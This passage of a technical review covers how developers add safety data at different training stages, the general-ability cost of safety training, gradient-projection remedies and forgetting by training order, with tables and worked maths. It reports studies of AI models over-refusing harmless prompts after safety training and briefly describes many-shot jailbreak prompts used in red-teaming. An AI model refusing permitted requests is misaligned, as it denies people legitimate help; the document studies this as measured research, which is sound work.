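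The preference data may have contributed. Safety prompts made up about 15% of the pool that Ai2 drew on for DPO, but GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and did not rate harmlessness separately. For some harmful prompts, the highest-rated response could have been one that complied. The final stage then rewarded correct maths answers and following precise instructions, so it did not reinforce refusals.

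The same stages seem to have reduced over-refusal. Accuracy on XSTest, which counts both refusals of unsafe prompts and answers to safe ones as correct, rose from 90.4% to 93.3%. The model was refusing fewer harmful requests on the other tests, so the gain most likely came from answering more of the safe prompts. Preference training can therefore correct a model that refuses too much or too little. For Llama 3, Meta put both adversarial and borderline prompts into the DPO data and used different mixes for different model sizes.

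Developers also can't find many of a model's mistakes until they have trained it. Meta's testers repeatedly attacked Llama 3 during development, and the developers used the results to improve the safety data. For example, long-context models are vulnerable to prompts that contain hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The developers added training examples in which the model behaves safely after such a prompt. This greatly reduced violations, even with 256 harmful examples in the prompt, and had little or no effect on false refusals. They also found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so they added adversarial and borderline examples for each language while tracking violations and false refusals.

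Meta trained Llama 2 in a similar sequence. After collecting only a few thousand written demonstrations of safe responses, the developers switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's responses and a reward model learns from their choices. By then the model often wrote more detailed safe responses than the annotators did. The developers also compared versions of the model trained with and without adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning. The version trained with them scored higher on safety and not noticeably lower on helpfulness.

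In the last and narrowest correction, the developers placed a safety instruction before an adversarial prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Doing the same with ordinary prompts caused more false refusals, and even on adversarial prompts the method made some good answers vague. They therefore used it only on adversarial prompts and kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one. This selection required the current model's answer to each prompt, so the correction could not have been part of the original mix.

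Correcting a model at a later training stage also takes less computing time. Instruction tuning for Tülu 3 70B took 50 hours on 64 graphics processors, while DPO took 19 hours on the same number. Repeating only DPO to fix a problem would therefore take about 19 hours, while repeating instruction tuning would take about 69, because DPO would have to be run again afterwards.

None of these developers published a comparison of training runs with the same safety data in the main mix, in a later stage, or in both. The Llama 2 comparison shows that later safety data can add to the effect of earlier safety data, but it doesn't show that dividing a fixed amount between the two stages works best.

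### Putting safety data into pretraining

A developer can also go further back than mixed retraining and change the pretraining data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and treated them according to the score:

- For pages scoring 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text to keep the information and explain the risks. A postcard of a lynching, for instance, became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism.
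- For pages scoring 4 or 5, it wrote dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a refusal with reasons. It then turned these dialogues into educational articles on the ethics of the subject.

The researchers also inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the tag when a text was becoming harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses those predictions to compare several possible continuations as the model writes, and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

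Before any instruction tuning, the ordinary pretrained model produced harmful content 44% of the time when given the beginning of a harmful text to continue, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. Maini and colleagues then tuned every model on the same instruction mix, about 10% of which was refusal data, and describe all the resulting harmful-compliance rates as near zero, though they also say that later fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate to 38.8%, which implies a starting point of about 10%. On plain harmful requests, an ordinary instruction mix with safety data removed most of the difference that pretraining had made.

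The difference returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems. The next table shows how often models with different pretraining data complied with harmful requests after that step.

| Pretraining data | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages + rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
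| The above + educational articles | 20.0% |
| The above + harmfulness tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removing harmful pages without replacing them made the model slightly less safe than leaving them in. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material cannot learn how to respond to it. Meta's developers had similarly noticed that Llama 2 models needed fewer safety examples later when their pretraining data was filtered less aggressively. The tags also worked far better in pretraining than in instruction tuning. When the researchers introduced them only during instruction tuning, the rate after maths training was about 30%.

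General ability was about the same as with ordinary pretraining. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. The researchers found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. In their plot's caption they describe an improvement, but in their introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

Several of the same researchers later tested when to introduce safety data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model had the rewritten and refusal data from the beginning. Others had only safe web data for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a final one had only safe data throughout.

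With ordinary decoding, the models that started on safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The model pretrained entirely on safe data was the least safe before instruction tuning, as in the earlier result. After fine-tuning on maths, the model that started on safety data at 20% did best. SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the beginning of pretraining, probably because the model had longer to learn what they meant.

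Adding safety data early did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% with safety data from the beginning, 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for safe data only. With normal decoding, models that started earlier refused slightly fewer ordinary Alpaca requests, though few Alpaca prompts look dangerous. With SafeBeam, an early start modestly increased refusals.

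Models that started on safety data later also saw less of it in total, so they differ in both timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. But a moderate amount could be best regardless of when it is introduced. Varying the starting point while keeping the amount of safety data constant would settle whether timing matters.

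*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining data as a powerful way to influence a model's behaviour, but warns that experiments with it can be costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Each change to the data requires another pretraining run, so a developer who discovers a new weakness shortly before release is likely to correct it with fine-tuning, regardless of how the model was pretrained.

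Developers can add safety data with less compute during mid-training, a shorter stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B models with and without their safety mid-training, after instruction tuning on responses the models had generated themselves. Mid-training cut the harmful-compliance rate from 11.4% to 5.9% and raised the general-ability score from 63.7% to 75.0%. Some of the gain in ability may come from the extra training on written-out reasoning, which the comparison model did not receive.

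## What safety training costs in general ability, and why

Safety training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In the experiments below, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to 39 points in average score on reasoning tests. The largest losses come from training on safety data alone, particularly when the responses differ greatly from what the model would have written itself.

### Measuring the loss

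Sun and colleagues write the alignment tax as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Here Φ is the score on a test of general ability. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on reasoning the same way and counts only a drop as a tax.

The definition attributes the whole difference to safety training without identifying what went wrong. A model loses the same point for refusing a harmless maths problem as for getting it wrong, so over-refusal can look like lost ability.

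Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trace research on the alignment tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. A year later, OpenAI's developers used an early form of replay to limit the tax in InstructGPT. While training the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, they also kept training it to predict ordinary pretraining text.

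According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they compared, model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training, worked best.

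### How a safety step can raise the loss on general data

Let *L*gen be the average loss on some general examples, and let *g*gen be its gradient, the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

$$L_{\text{gen}}(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx L_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \langle g_{\text{gen}}, \Delta\theta \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product: multiply the matching entries and add the results. A safety step moves the weights by −η*g*safe, where η is the learning rate and *g*safe is the gradient of the safety loss. It therefore changes the general loss by about

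$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{gen}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

Gradient interference occurs when the gradients of the safety loss and the general loss point in broadly opposite directions. Their dot product is then negative, and the safety step raises the general loss. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step lowers both losses.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradients of its general and safety losses are *g*gen = (3, 4) and *g*safe = (2, −4), and the step size is η = 0.01. The dot product of the gradients is 6 − 16 = −10, so an ordinary safety step raises the general loss by about 0.10. It lowers the safety loss by about 0.01 × (2² + 4²) = 0.20.

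Orthogonal projection removes the part of the safety gradient that causes this. It subtracts a multiple *c* of *g*gen, chosen so that what remains is perpendicular to *g*gen:

$$\langle g_{\text{safe}} - c\,g_{\text{gen}},\; g_{\text{gen}} \rangle = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{\langle g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{gen}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2} = \frac{-10}{25} = -0.4$$

The projected gradient is (2, −4) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (3.2, −2.4).

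| | Change in weights | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | (−0.020, 0.040) | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Projected step | (−0.032, 0.024) | −0.16 | 0 |

The projected step keeps 80% of the safety improvement, and no other direction that leaves the general loss unchanged lowers the safety loss faster. *g*safe is the sum of a part along *g*gen and a part perpendicular to it. Any step that leaves the general loss unchanged has a dot product of zero with the part along *g*gen, so only the perpendicular part can affect the safety loss. The projected step moves directly against that part, which lowers the loss fastest.

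Sun and colleagues built a training method called OGPSA on this idea. It measures a separate gradient for each ability the developer wants to protect. Before removing these directions from the safety gradient, it makes them perpendicular to one another so that it doesn't subtract any overlap twice. With *U* as the matrix whose columns are the resulting unit vectors, the projected gradient is

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U\,(U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}})$$

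The main experiments used two reference directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each measured on 200 examples. The rule removes any overlap between a safety step and these directions, whether positive or negative, so it also discards any part of the step that would have improved general ability.

The guarantee covers only the chosen reference losses, and only for very small steps. Over a step of practical size, the gradient changes. If the general loss in the example had a curvature of 50 in every direction, the projected step would still raise it by ½ × 50 × (0.032² + 0.024²) = 0.04. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses this effect in the opposite case, where ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety. Even when the first gradient has almost no overlap with the sensitive directions, curvature can bend later gradients towards them.

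OGPSA therefore remeasures its reference gradients every 30 steps in supervised training and every five in DPO. When Qwen 2.5 was tested after DPO on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the projection helped only with regular remeasuring. The model answered 3.35% of questions correctly with regular remeasuring, 1.50% when the researchers measured the gradients only once, and 1.57% without projection.

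### Ten thousand refusals

Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and paired them with refusals written by GPT-4o mini. For DPO, the rejected response to each prompt was its most unsafe answer in the original dataset.

The experiments compared OGPSA with plain training, LoRA, merging and replay. The replay runs added 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, which has several scored answers for each prompt, and used the highest-scored answer as the target.

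The table gives the Llama result first and the Qwen result second. StrongReject measures how well a model resists two attacks that rewrite harmful requests. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 / 44.8 | 67.3 / 64.3 | 1.9 / 3.3 | 71.1 / 73.5 | 46.3 / 77.6 |
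| Supervised | 97.3 / 90.5 | 57.1 / 57.3 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 70.0 / 72.0 | 41.9 / 69.5 |
| Supervised + replay | 71.4 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 53.4 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 67.4 / 69.9 | 42.5 / 75.4 |
| Supervised + merging | 77.3 / 66.7 | 64.0 / 61.7 | 1.4 / 2.2 | 70.6 / 72.6 | 44.9 / 73.8 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 96.6 / 95.5 | 51.2 / 51.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 69.1 / 71.5 | 40.7 / 69.8 |
| Supervised, OGPSA | 94.8 / 87.4 | 60.3 / 63.0 | 2.9 / 3.6 | 70.9 / 73.2 | 43.6 / 69.7 |
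| DPO | 97.7 / 63.6 | 41.2 / 63.2 | 0.3 / 1.6 | 66.2 / 73.4 | 33.2 / 74.6 |
| DPO + replay | 57.3 / 46.9 | 64.5 / 62.9 | 2.6 / 3.3 | 71.4 / 73.2 | 50.3 / 76.7 |
| DPO + merging | 73.2 / 50.1 | 63.4 / 62.5 | 1.3 / 2.6 | 70.4 / 74.0 | 45.4 / 76.3 |
| DPO, LoRA | 87.4 / 69.0 | 59.0 / 61.6 | 0.6 / 1.0 | 69.6 / 73.4 | 43.1 / 72.8 |
| DPO, OGPSA | 85.9 / 72.6 | 63.8 / 63.4 | 3.1 / 3.4 | 71.6 / 72.8 | 49.6 / 74.1 |

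Plain supervised training made Llama far more resistant to the attacks, but afterward it followed every instruction on only 309 of 541 IFEval prompts, down from 364. That drop is too large to be chance. Its MMLU score fell by only one point, so the model seems to have kept its knowledge but become worse at following instructions.

Some of the apparent loss may be over-refusal, since the plain runs trained only on refusals. Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show whether the model refused an instruction or tried to follow it and failed.

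When the reference gradient was measured on 200 grade-school maths problems alone, Qwen's SimpleQA score after supervised training rose from 0.8% to 3.4%. Maths problems don't contain the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the projection probably preserved the model's readiness to give a definite answer rather than the facts themselves.

Replay worked badly in supervised training. It lowered Llama's StrongReject score by 26 points and recovered only eight of the 55 IFEval prompts the model had lost. Qwen's IFEval score fell further than it had without replay, and MMLU fell further on both models. Training on UltraFeedback's answers apparently reduces general ability in itself. In DPO, replay restored Llama's general scores almost completely, but it did so largely by cancelling the safety training, since the StrongReject score also returned to within a point of where it started.

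Merging recovered part of the lost general ability but lost part of the safety gain, as one would expect from averaging two sets of weights. LoRA kept most of the safety gain, but in supervised training both models scored about six points lower on IFEval with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.000001 for the other runs, so the difference may not be due to LoRA itself.

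OGPSA usually offered the best compromise, but not on every test. In supervised training, it recovered little of Qwen's loss on AdvGLUE, whereas replay recovered most of it. In DPO, it lowered Llama's StrongReject score by 12 points but raised Qwen's by nine. On IFEval, it beat plain supervised training by 31 prompts for Qwen but only 17 for Llama. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, and the gain for Llama could be chance.

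The summary measure makes the advantage look larger than the separate scores do because it averages the percentage changes on all ten tests. Llama's rise from 1.9% to 2.9% on SimpleQA counts as a 52% gain, while the IFEval loss from plain supervised training counts as only 15%.

### Why did replay weaken safety here?

When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on VLGuard, adding 5,000 general examples only slightly reduced the number of refusals. Several differences between the two experiments could explain why replay did much more damage in Sun and colleagues' work, but nobody has tested any of them directly.

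One possible explanation is the length of the examples. The safety data came to 3.97 million input tokens, and adding the same number of UltraFeedback examples raised the total to 25.21 million. General text therefore made up 84% of the tokens but only half of the examples. If the training software averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, long general answers affect training much more than short refusals. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because in mixed retraining on VLGuard, refusals made up just 0.3% of the examples and still worked on requests similar to the training data.

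Another possibility is that some UltraFeedback answers taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Sun and colleagues chose the answers by score and describe no safety filter. A high-scoring answer to a harmful or borderline prompt may comply with it, and training on that answer would directly counteract the training on refusals.

UltraFeedback is also a substitute for the models' original instruction data. The substitution alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Alpaca, a substitute for LLaVA's data, preserved safety almost as well as the original data did.

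Finally, the tests differed in difficulty. The StrongReject scores above come from attacks, whereas the VLGuard comparison with and without general data used mostly plain requests. On the plain unsafe prompts in XSTest, replay did not lower Llama's refusal rate, which was 85.5% with replay and 83.0% without it. Qwen's rate, however, fell from 87.0% without replay to 77.5% with it. Replay may therefore mainly weaken refusal of requests that don't resemble the safety examples.

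Filtering UltraFeedback for harmful compliance, and separately cutting it to the same number of tokens as the safety data, would test the first two explanations. Replay also slowed training to just over four hours, compared with just under two for plain training and about three for OGPSA.

### Protecting a layer's outputs

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply projection to reinforcement learning in a different way. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the original model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix *K*. If a layer has weights *W* and training changes them by Δ, then

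$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K$$

When Δ*K* = 0, the layer gives the same output as before for all the recorded inputs. The method, NSPO, restricts each safety update to changes that satisfy this condition. With real data almost no change satisfies it exactly, so NSPO also allows changes in directions where the recorded inputs have only small components.

On Llama 3 8B, NSPO cut harmful compliance on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, while the GSM8K maths score stayed about the same (75.4% before, 76.4% after). Ordinary DPO on safety labels cut harmful compliance only to 5.7% and lowered the GSM8K score to 62.6%.

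DPO on helpfulness labels from the same dataset lowered the GSM8K score even more, to 60.0%, although it made the model much less safe. Refusals therefore can't be the only cause of the loss. Fine-tuning on this dataset seems to have hurt the model's maths whichever behaviour it rewarded. Qwen 2.5 lost about one point or less in both cases.

Niu and colleagues also tried a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages changes to the model's output probabilities. It preserved general ability but severely weakened the safety gains. The penalty applies to every change in behaviour, including the intended one, whereas projection is designed to block only changes that affect general tasks.

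Projection can't perfectly separate safety training from general ability. As the researchers increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, NSPO preserved more ability but improved safety less, because protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions free. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, 2026) reports a more basic obstacle in five Llama and Qwen models, where the directions in weight space that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour. If so, blocking every direction that matters for general ability would also block some of the safety training.

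### When the two goals really conflict

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the best model that training could reach, whereas gradient interference describes a single training step. The theory covers a developer who teaches an already aligned model a new task and wants to keep it safe, which is the reverse of adding safety to a capable model. The developer minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on a set of safety examples.

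Their main result limits how far the task loss can end up above its minimum:

$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} p(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{safe responses to } x \,\Vert\, \text{task responses to } x\bigr)$$

The sum covers only prompts that could appear in both datasets. For each prompt, *p*(*x*) is its share of the safety data and *D*KL measures how much the two sets of target responses differ. Suppose 2% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, *D*KL is 3 for each of them, and λ is 0.5. The task loss is then at most 0.5 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.03 above its minimum. If the two datasets share no prompts, the task loss does not rise above its minimum.

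The theory therefore implies that a model can learn to refuse to explain burglary without getting worse at algebra. But it assumes that the model can represent the right response to every prompt and that training finds the best solution. A short training run on refusals alone doesn't minimise any general loss, so the damage it does isn't evidence that safety and ability are incompatible.

A second result covers developers who lack the original safety data and use a substitute. The closer the substitute's prompts and responses are to the originals, the more safety the model keeps. The algebra doesn't depend on which dataset is about safety, so the same reasoning should apply to substitutes for general data.

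Chen and colleagues' experiments support the theory only indirectly, because they involve no refusals. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers from GPT-4, and treated the resulting behavior as the alignment to preserve. Substitute data preserved this alignment better when the answers came from GPT-4 than when an older OpenAI model answered the same prompts. Programming data, whose prompts overlap little with Orca's, conflicted least with the alignment.

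They also tested keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model, which preserved the alignment but limited the model's ability to learn the new task. Merging involves a similar trade-off when it moves a safety-trained model back towards its starting weights.

Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute that such trade-offs are usually inherent. They found that when ordinary fine-tuning made models less safe, poor training settings were often the cause. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps brought the rate of unsafe responses down from 16%. Settings could matter just as much when safety training damages general ability.

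Another objection is that analyses of gradient directions don't show how a change in the weights alters the probability of each response, as Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) point out in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Interference between gradients can therefore predict that a general loss will rise, but not whether the model will refuse, ramble or make mistakes.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

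Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually create them by giving an instruction-tuned model extra training, which can weaken its refusals, so they then have to make it safe again. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much general ability this safety training takes away. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. The DirectRefusal examples put the same short thought before each refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long chains of thought that another reasoning model wrote about each request.

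Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version. They then had s1.1-7B rewrite the thoughts and refusals in its own words before training on them. The two studies used different reasoning tests, so their reasoning scores are not comparable, but both measured harmful answers with BeaverTails.

| Model | Safety data | Reasoning score, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
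|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55.1% → 1.9% |

After DirectRefusal, the larger model scored lower on reasoning than the 40.8 of the Qwen model its developers had built it from. One likely reason is that the model learned to think briefly about everything. Each training example pairs a difficult request with a short stock thought, and the data has no maths problems with long reasoning to counter that pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model also refused or partly refused about half of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from none, so some wrong answers on the reasoning tests may have been refusals.

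Rewriting the data recovered 30 of the 39 lost points with almost no loss of safety. Xie and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how far the safety data depart from the model's usual way of writing. Their evidence is that larger amounts of unrewritten data made the model's answers to maths problems less like its original ones and lowered its accuracy. But accuracy with 600 unrewritten examples was 16.4% in one experiment and apparently 29.0% in another, so individual runs vary considerably. Rewriting also helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where the reasoning score rose only from 40.7 to 44.1.

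Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared three sources of training signal on five reasoning models:

- The original SafeChain responses, written by a larger model.
- ThinkSafe, in which the model writes its own responses. For harmful requests, it receives an instruction to refuse, and a classifier discards unsafe results.
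- Their own method, OPSA. The model answers without any special instruction while a frozen copy, which does have a safety instruction, scores each token. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards the copy's.

All three used both harmful and harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the average reasoning score, followed by the average rate of harmful answers.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
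|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 / 65.9% | 39.1 / 46.7% | 44.3 / 19.0% | 48.0 / 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 / 49.2% | 66.3 / 40.5% | 67.8 / 13.8% | 72.0 / 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 / 27.3% | 84.3 / 34.0% | 83.3 / 1.1% | 86.6 / 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 / 73.3% | 59.8 / 51.1% | 57.6 / 42.0% | 60.9 / 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 / 54.8% | 69.5 / 34.4% | 71.1 / 10.0% | 71.8 / 8.8% |

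ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by seven points on the smallest Qwen3 model and by less than one on the largest. The largest model gave fewer harmful answers before training, so training had less to change. OPSA kept more reasoning ability than ThinkSafe on all five models and cut harmful answers further on all but Qwen3-8B.

Fu and colleagues explain OPSA's advantage by looking at where in a response the safety instruction changes the model's choices. The instruction had the strongest effect in the first ten tokens, where the model starts to comply or refuse. OPSA makes large corrections there and hardly any where the model's predictions already match those of its frozen copy. Supervised training instead teaches the model to imitate every token of a complete response, and most of those tokens are unrelated to the decision to refuse.

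ThinkSafe and OPSA both increased over-refusal. ThinkSafe raised the refusal rate for harmless WildJailbreak prompts from under 1% to between 8% and 27%, depending on the model, and OPSA raised it to between 8% and 21%.

The losses in this study may also be milder because Fu and colleagues trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with five epochs at 0.00005 in the two studies of s1.1.

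LoRA is another way to limit the change. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA training on refusals made models about as safe as full fine-tuning while keeping reasoning close to its original level. Even a rank-one update, the smallest possible, was enough. This is consistent with the poor IFEval scores that Sun and colleagues found with LoRA, because following formatting instructions and solving maths problems are different abilities.

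Xie and colleagues also combined LoRA with their rewritten data. The model became safe, and its reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2. Their LoRA run on the original data can't serve as a comparison. Its scores on three safety tests are identical to the untrained model's, so either the training had no effect or the figures are wrong.

In November 2026, *SAVeR$^2$* proposed using reinforcement learning for most of the safety training. A short supervised stage first teaches the model to reason about safety. The method then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and rewards responses that pass several automatic checks. The model learns from its own responses, as in OPSA.

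### When the original data are unpublished

These experiments suggest several substitutes for unpublished instruction data.

The simplest general data to mix in is a public instruction dataset. Alpaca worked well for LLaVA, but UltraFeedback lowered MMLU scores and weakened resistance to attacks. It makes sense to remove answers that comply with harmful requests before mixing, and to count tokens as well as examples when setting the proportions.

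A developer can also keep the public prompts and have the finished model write the answers, as ThinkSafe does for its harmless prompts. The answers then match the model's own style. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this is important, and Chen and colleagues' theory would also support using such answers. But the answers also reproduce the model's existing faults. A model that already refuses many harmless requests, as Apertus does, would put refusals into its own general training data unless the developer filtered them out.

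Projection needs far fewer general examples. Sun and colleagues got similar results with 50 to 200 examples per ability, but the results depended on which abilities the examples covered. After DPO on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.9% with a reference set for helpfulness alone and 3.2% with one for truthfulness alone. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which abilities to protect, and should also test some that they left out.

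Merging and KL penalties need only the original weights, not general data. Both lost much of the safety gain in the experiments above, so they suit a model that has become safer than it needs to be. None of these studies compares the original data with both a public substitute and the model's own answers. That comparison would show how much an outsider loses by not having the original data.

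## Training order and how long safety lasts

A model trained on safety in one stage and something else in the next usually loses some of its safety. In the main controlled test of training order, models lost an average of 18 percentage points of accuracy on safety tasks learned first and 4 points on ability tasks learned first. Adding a little safety data to the later stage can prevent most of the loss, but it can also make the model refuse many more harmless requests.

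### Why the last stage has an advantage

When a developer trains a model on task A and then on task B, the second stage starts from weights that suit A, but its loss measures only performance on B. A change that helps with B and harms A still lowers the loss, so training makes that change. Researchers call the resulting decline in performance on A catastrophic forgetting.

Joint training shuffles examples of tasks A and B into a single run. Neither task comes last, and a change to the model that harms either one raises part of the loss.

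Post-hoc safety fine-tuning trains the model on safety last, which favours safety but puts general ability at risk, because later training can weaken what the model learned earlier. Mixed retraining avoids this trade-off by teaching both together, but only until the next fine-tuning stage. If a hospital later fine-tunes the model on medical questions alone, the model's safety is at risk whichever method the developer used.

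### The same tasks in both orders

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on nine pairs of tasks, each in both orders. They started from the pretrained model because refusals by the chat version could have distorted the measurements. The ability tasks were ARC (school science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning with five choices) and CommonsenseQA 2 (statements to answer with yes or no). The safety tasks were:

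- ToxiGenQA, in which the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not toxic.
- BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. When a question gives too little information, the right answer is "can't answer".
- SaFeRDialogues, in which the model replies in a conversation where a speaker has said something offensive. A classifier judges whether the reply is safe.

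Each stage ran for 100 steps, and the results are averages of three runs. Forgetting is the accuracy on the first task before the second stage, minus the accuracy on it afterwards:

$$\text{Forgetting}_A = \text{Acc}_A(\theta_A) - \text{Acc}_A(\theta_{AB})$$

The table gives forgetting in percentage points. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Pair of tasks | Ability forgotten when learned first | Safety forgotten when learned first |
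|---|---|---|
| ARC and ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC and BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC and SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA and ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA and BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA and SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 and ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 and BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 and SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |
| Average | 3.8 | 17.9 |

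Safety lost more points than ability in every pair, but the size of the loss varied widely. Scores on SaFeRDialogues never fell by more than 4.4 points, while training on BBQ after CommonsenseQA lowered ability by 16.9 points. A few large losses dominate the averages. The median loss was 0.4 points for ability and 6.9 for safety.

Some ability scores had little room to fall. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2 started at only about 61%, and guessing gives about 50%. Training on BBQ then removed two thirds of that margin over guessing. In the opposite order, BBQ lost only about a fifth of its much larger margin, so by this measure ability lost more than safety in this pair. In the other pairs, safety still lost more. ARC, for example, started at 77%, with a guessing rate of 25%, but never lost more than about one point.

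The bigger limitation is that none of these tasks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can forget how to label insults without becoming more likely to write them. BBQ partly tests reasoning, since many of its questions contain enough information to answer. SaFeRDialogues, the task most like ordinary conversation, showed the least forgetting. Conversational skills may last longer than multiple-choice skills, or the classifier that scores the replies may miss some of the forgetting.

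Forgetting also differed between groups, which the average scores did not show. After all three ability tasks, forgetting on ToxiGenQA was greatest for statements about Muslims, exceeding the average by 10 points in the worst case.

### Sharp and flat minima

Ung and colleagues suggest that safety training ends at a point where small changes to the weights do more damage. At the end of the first stage, the weights are near a minimum of that task's loss, so its gradient is close to zero. What remains is the effect of curvature:

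$$L_A(\theta_{AB}) - L_A(\theta_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

Δθ is the change in the weights during the second stage. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix that describes the curvature of the first task's loss, and ρ(*H*) is the curvature in the steepest direction. Forgetting can be large if the minimum is sharp or if the second stage changes the weights a lot.

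A model with a single weight *w* and invented numbers shows how this makes order matter. The safety loss has a curvature of 100 and its minimum at *w* = 0.1, and the ability loss has a curvature of 10 and its minimum at *w* = 0. Both losses are zero at their minimum, and each training stage runs until its loss reaches that minimum.

| Training | Final weight | Safety loss | Ability loss | Total |
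|---|---|---|---|---|
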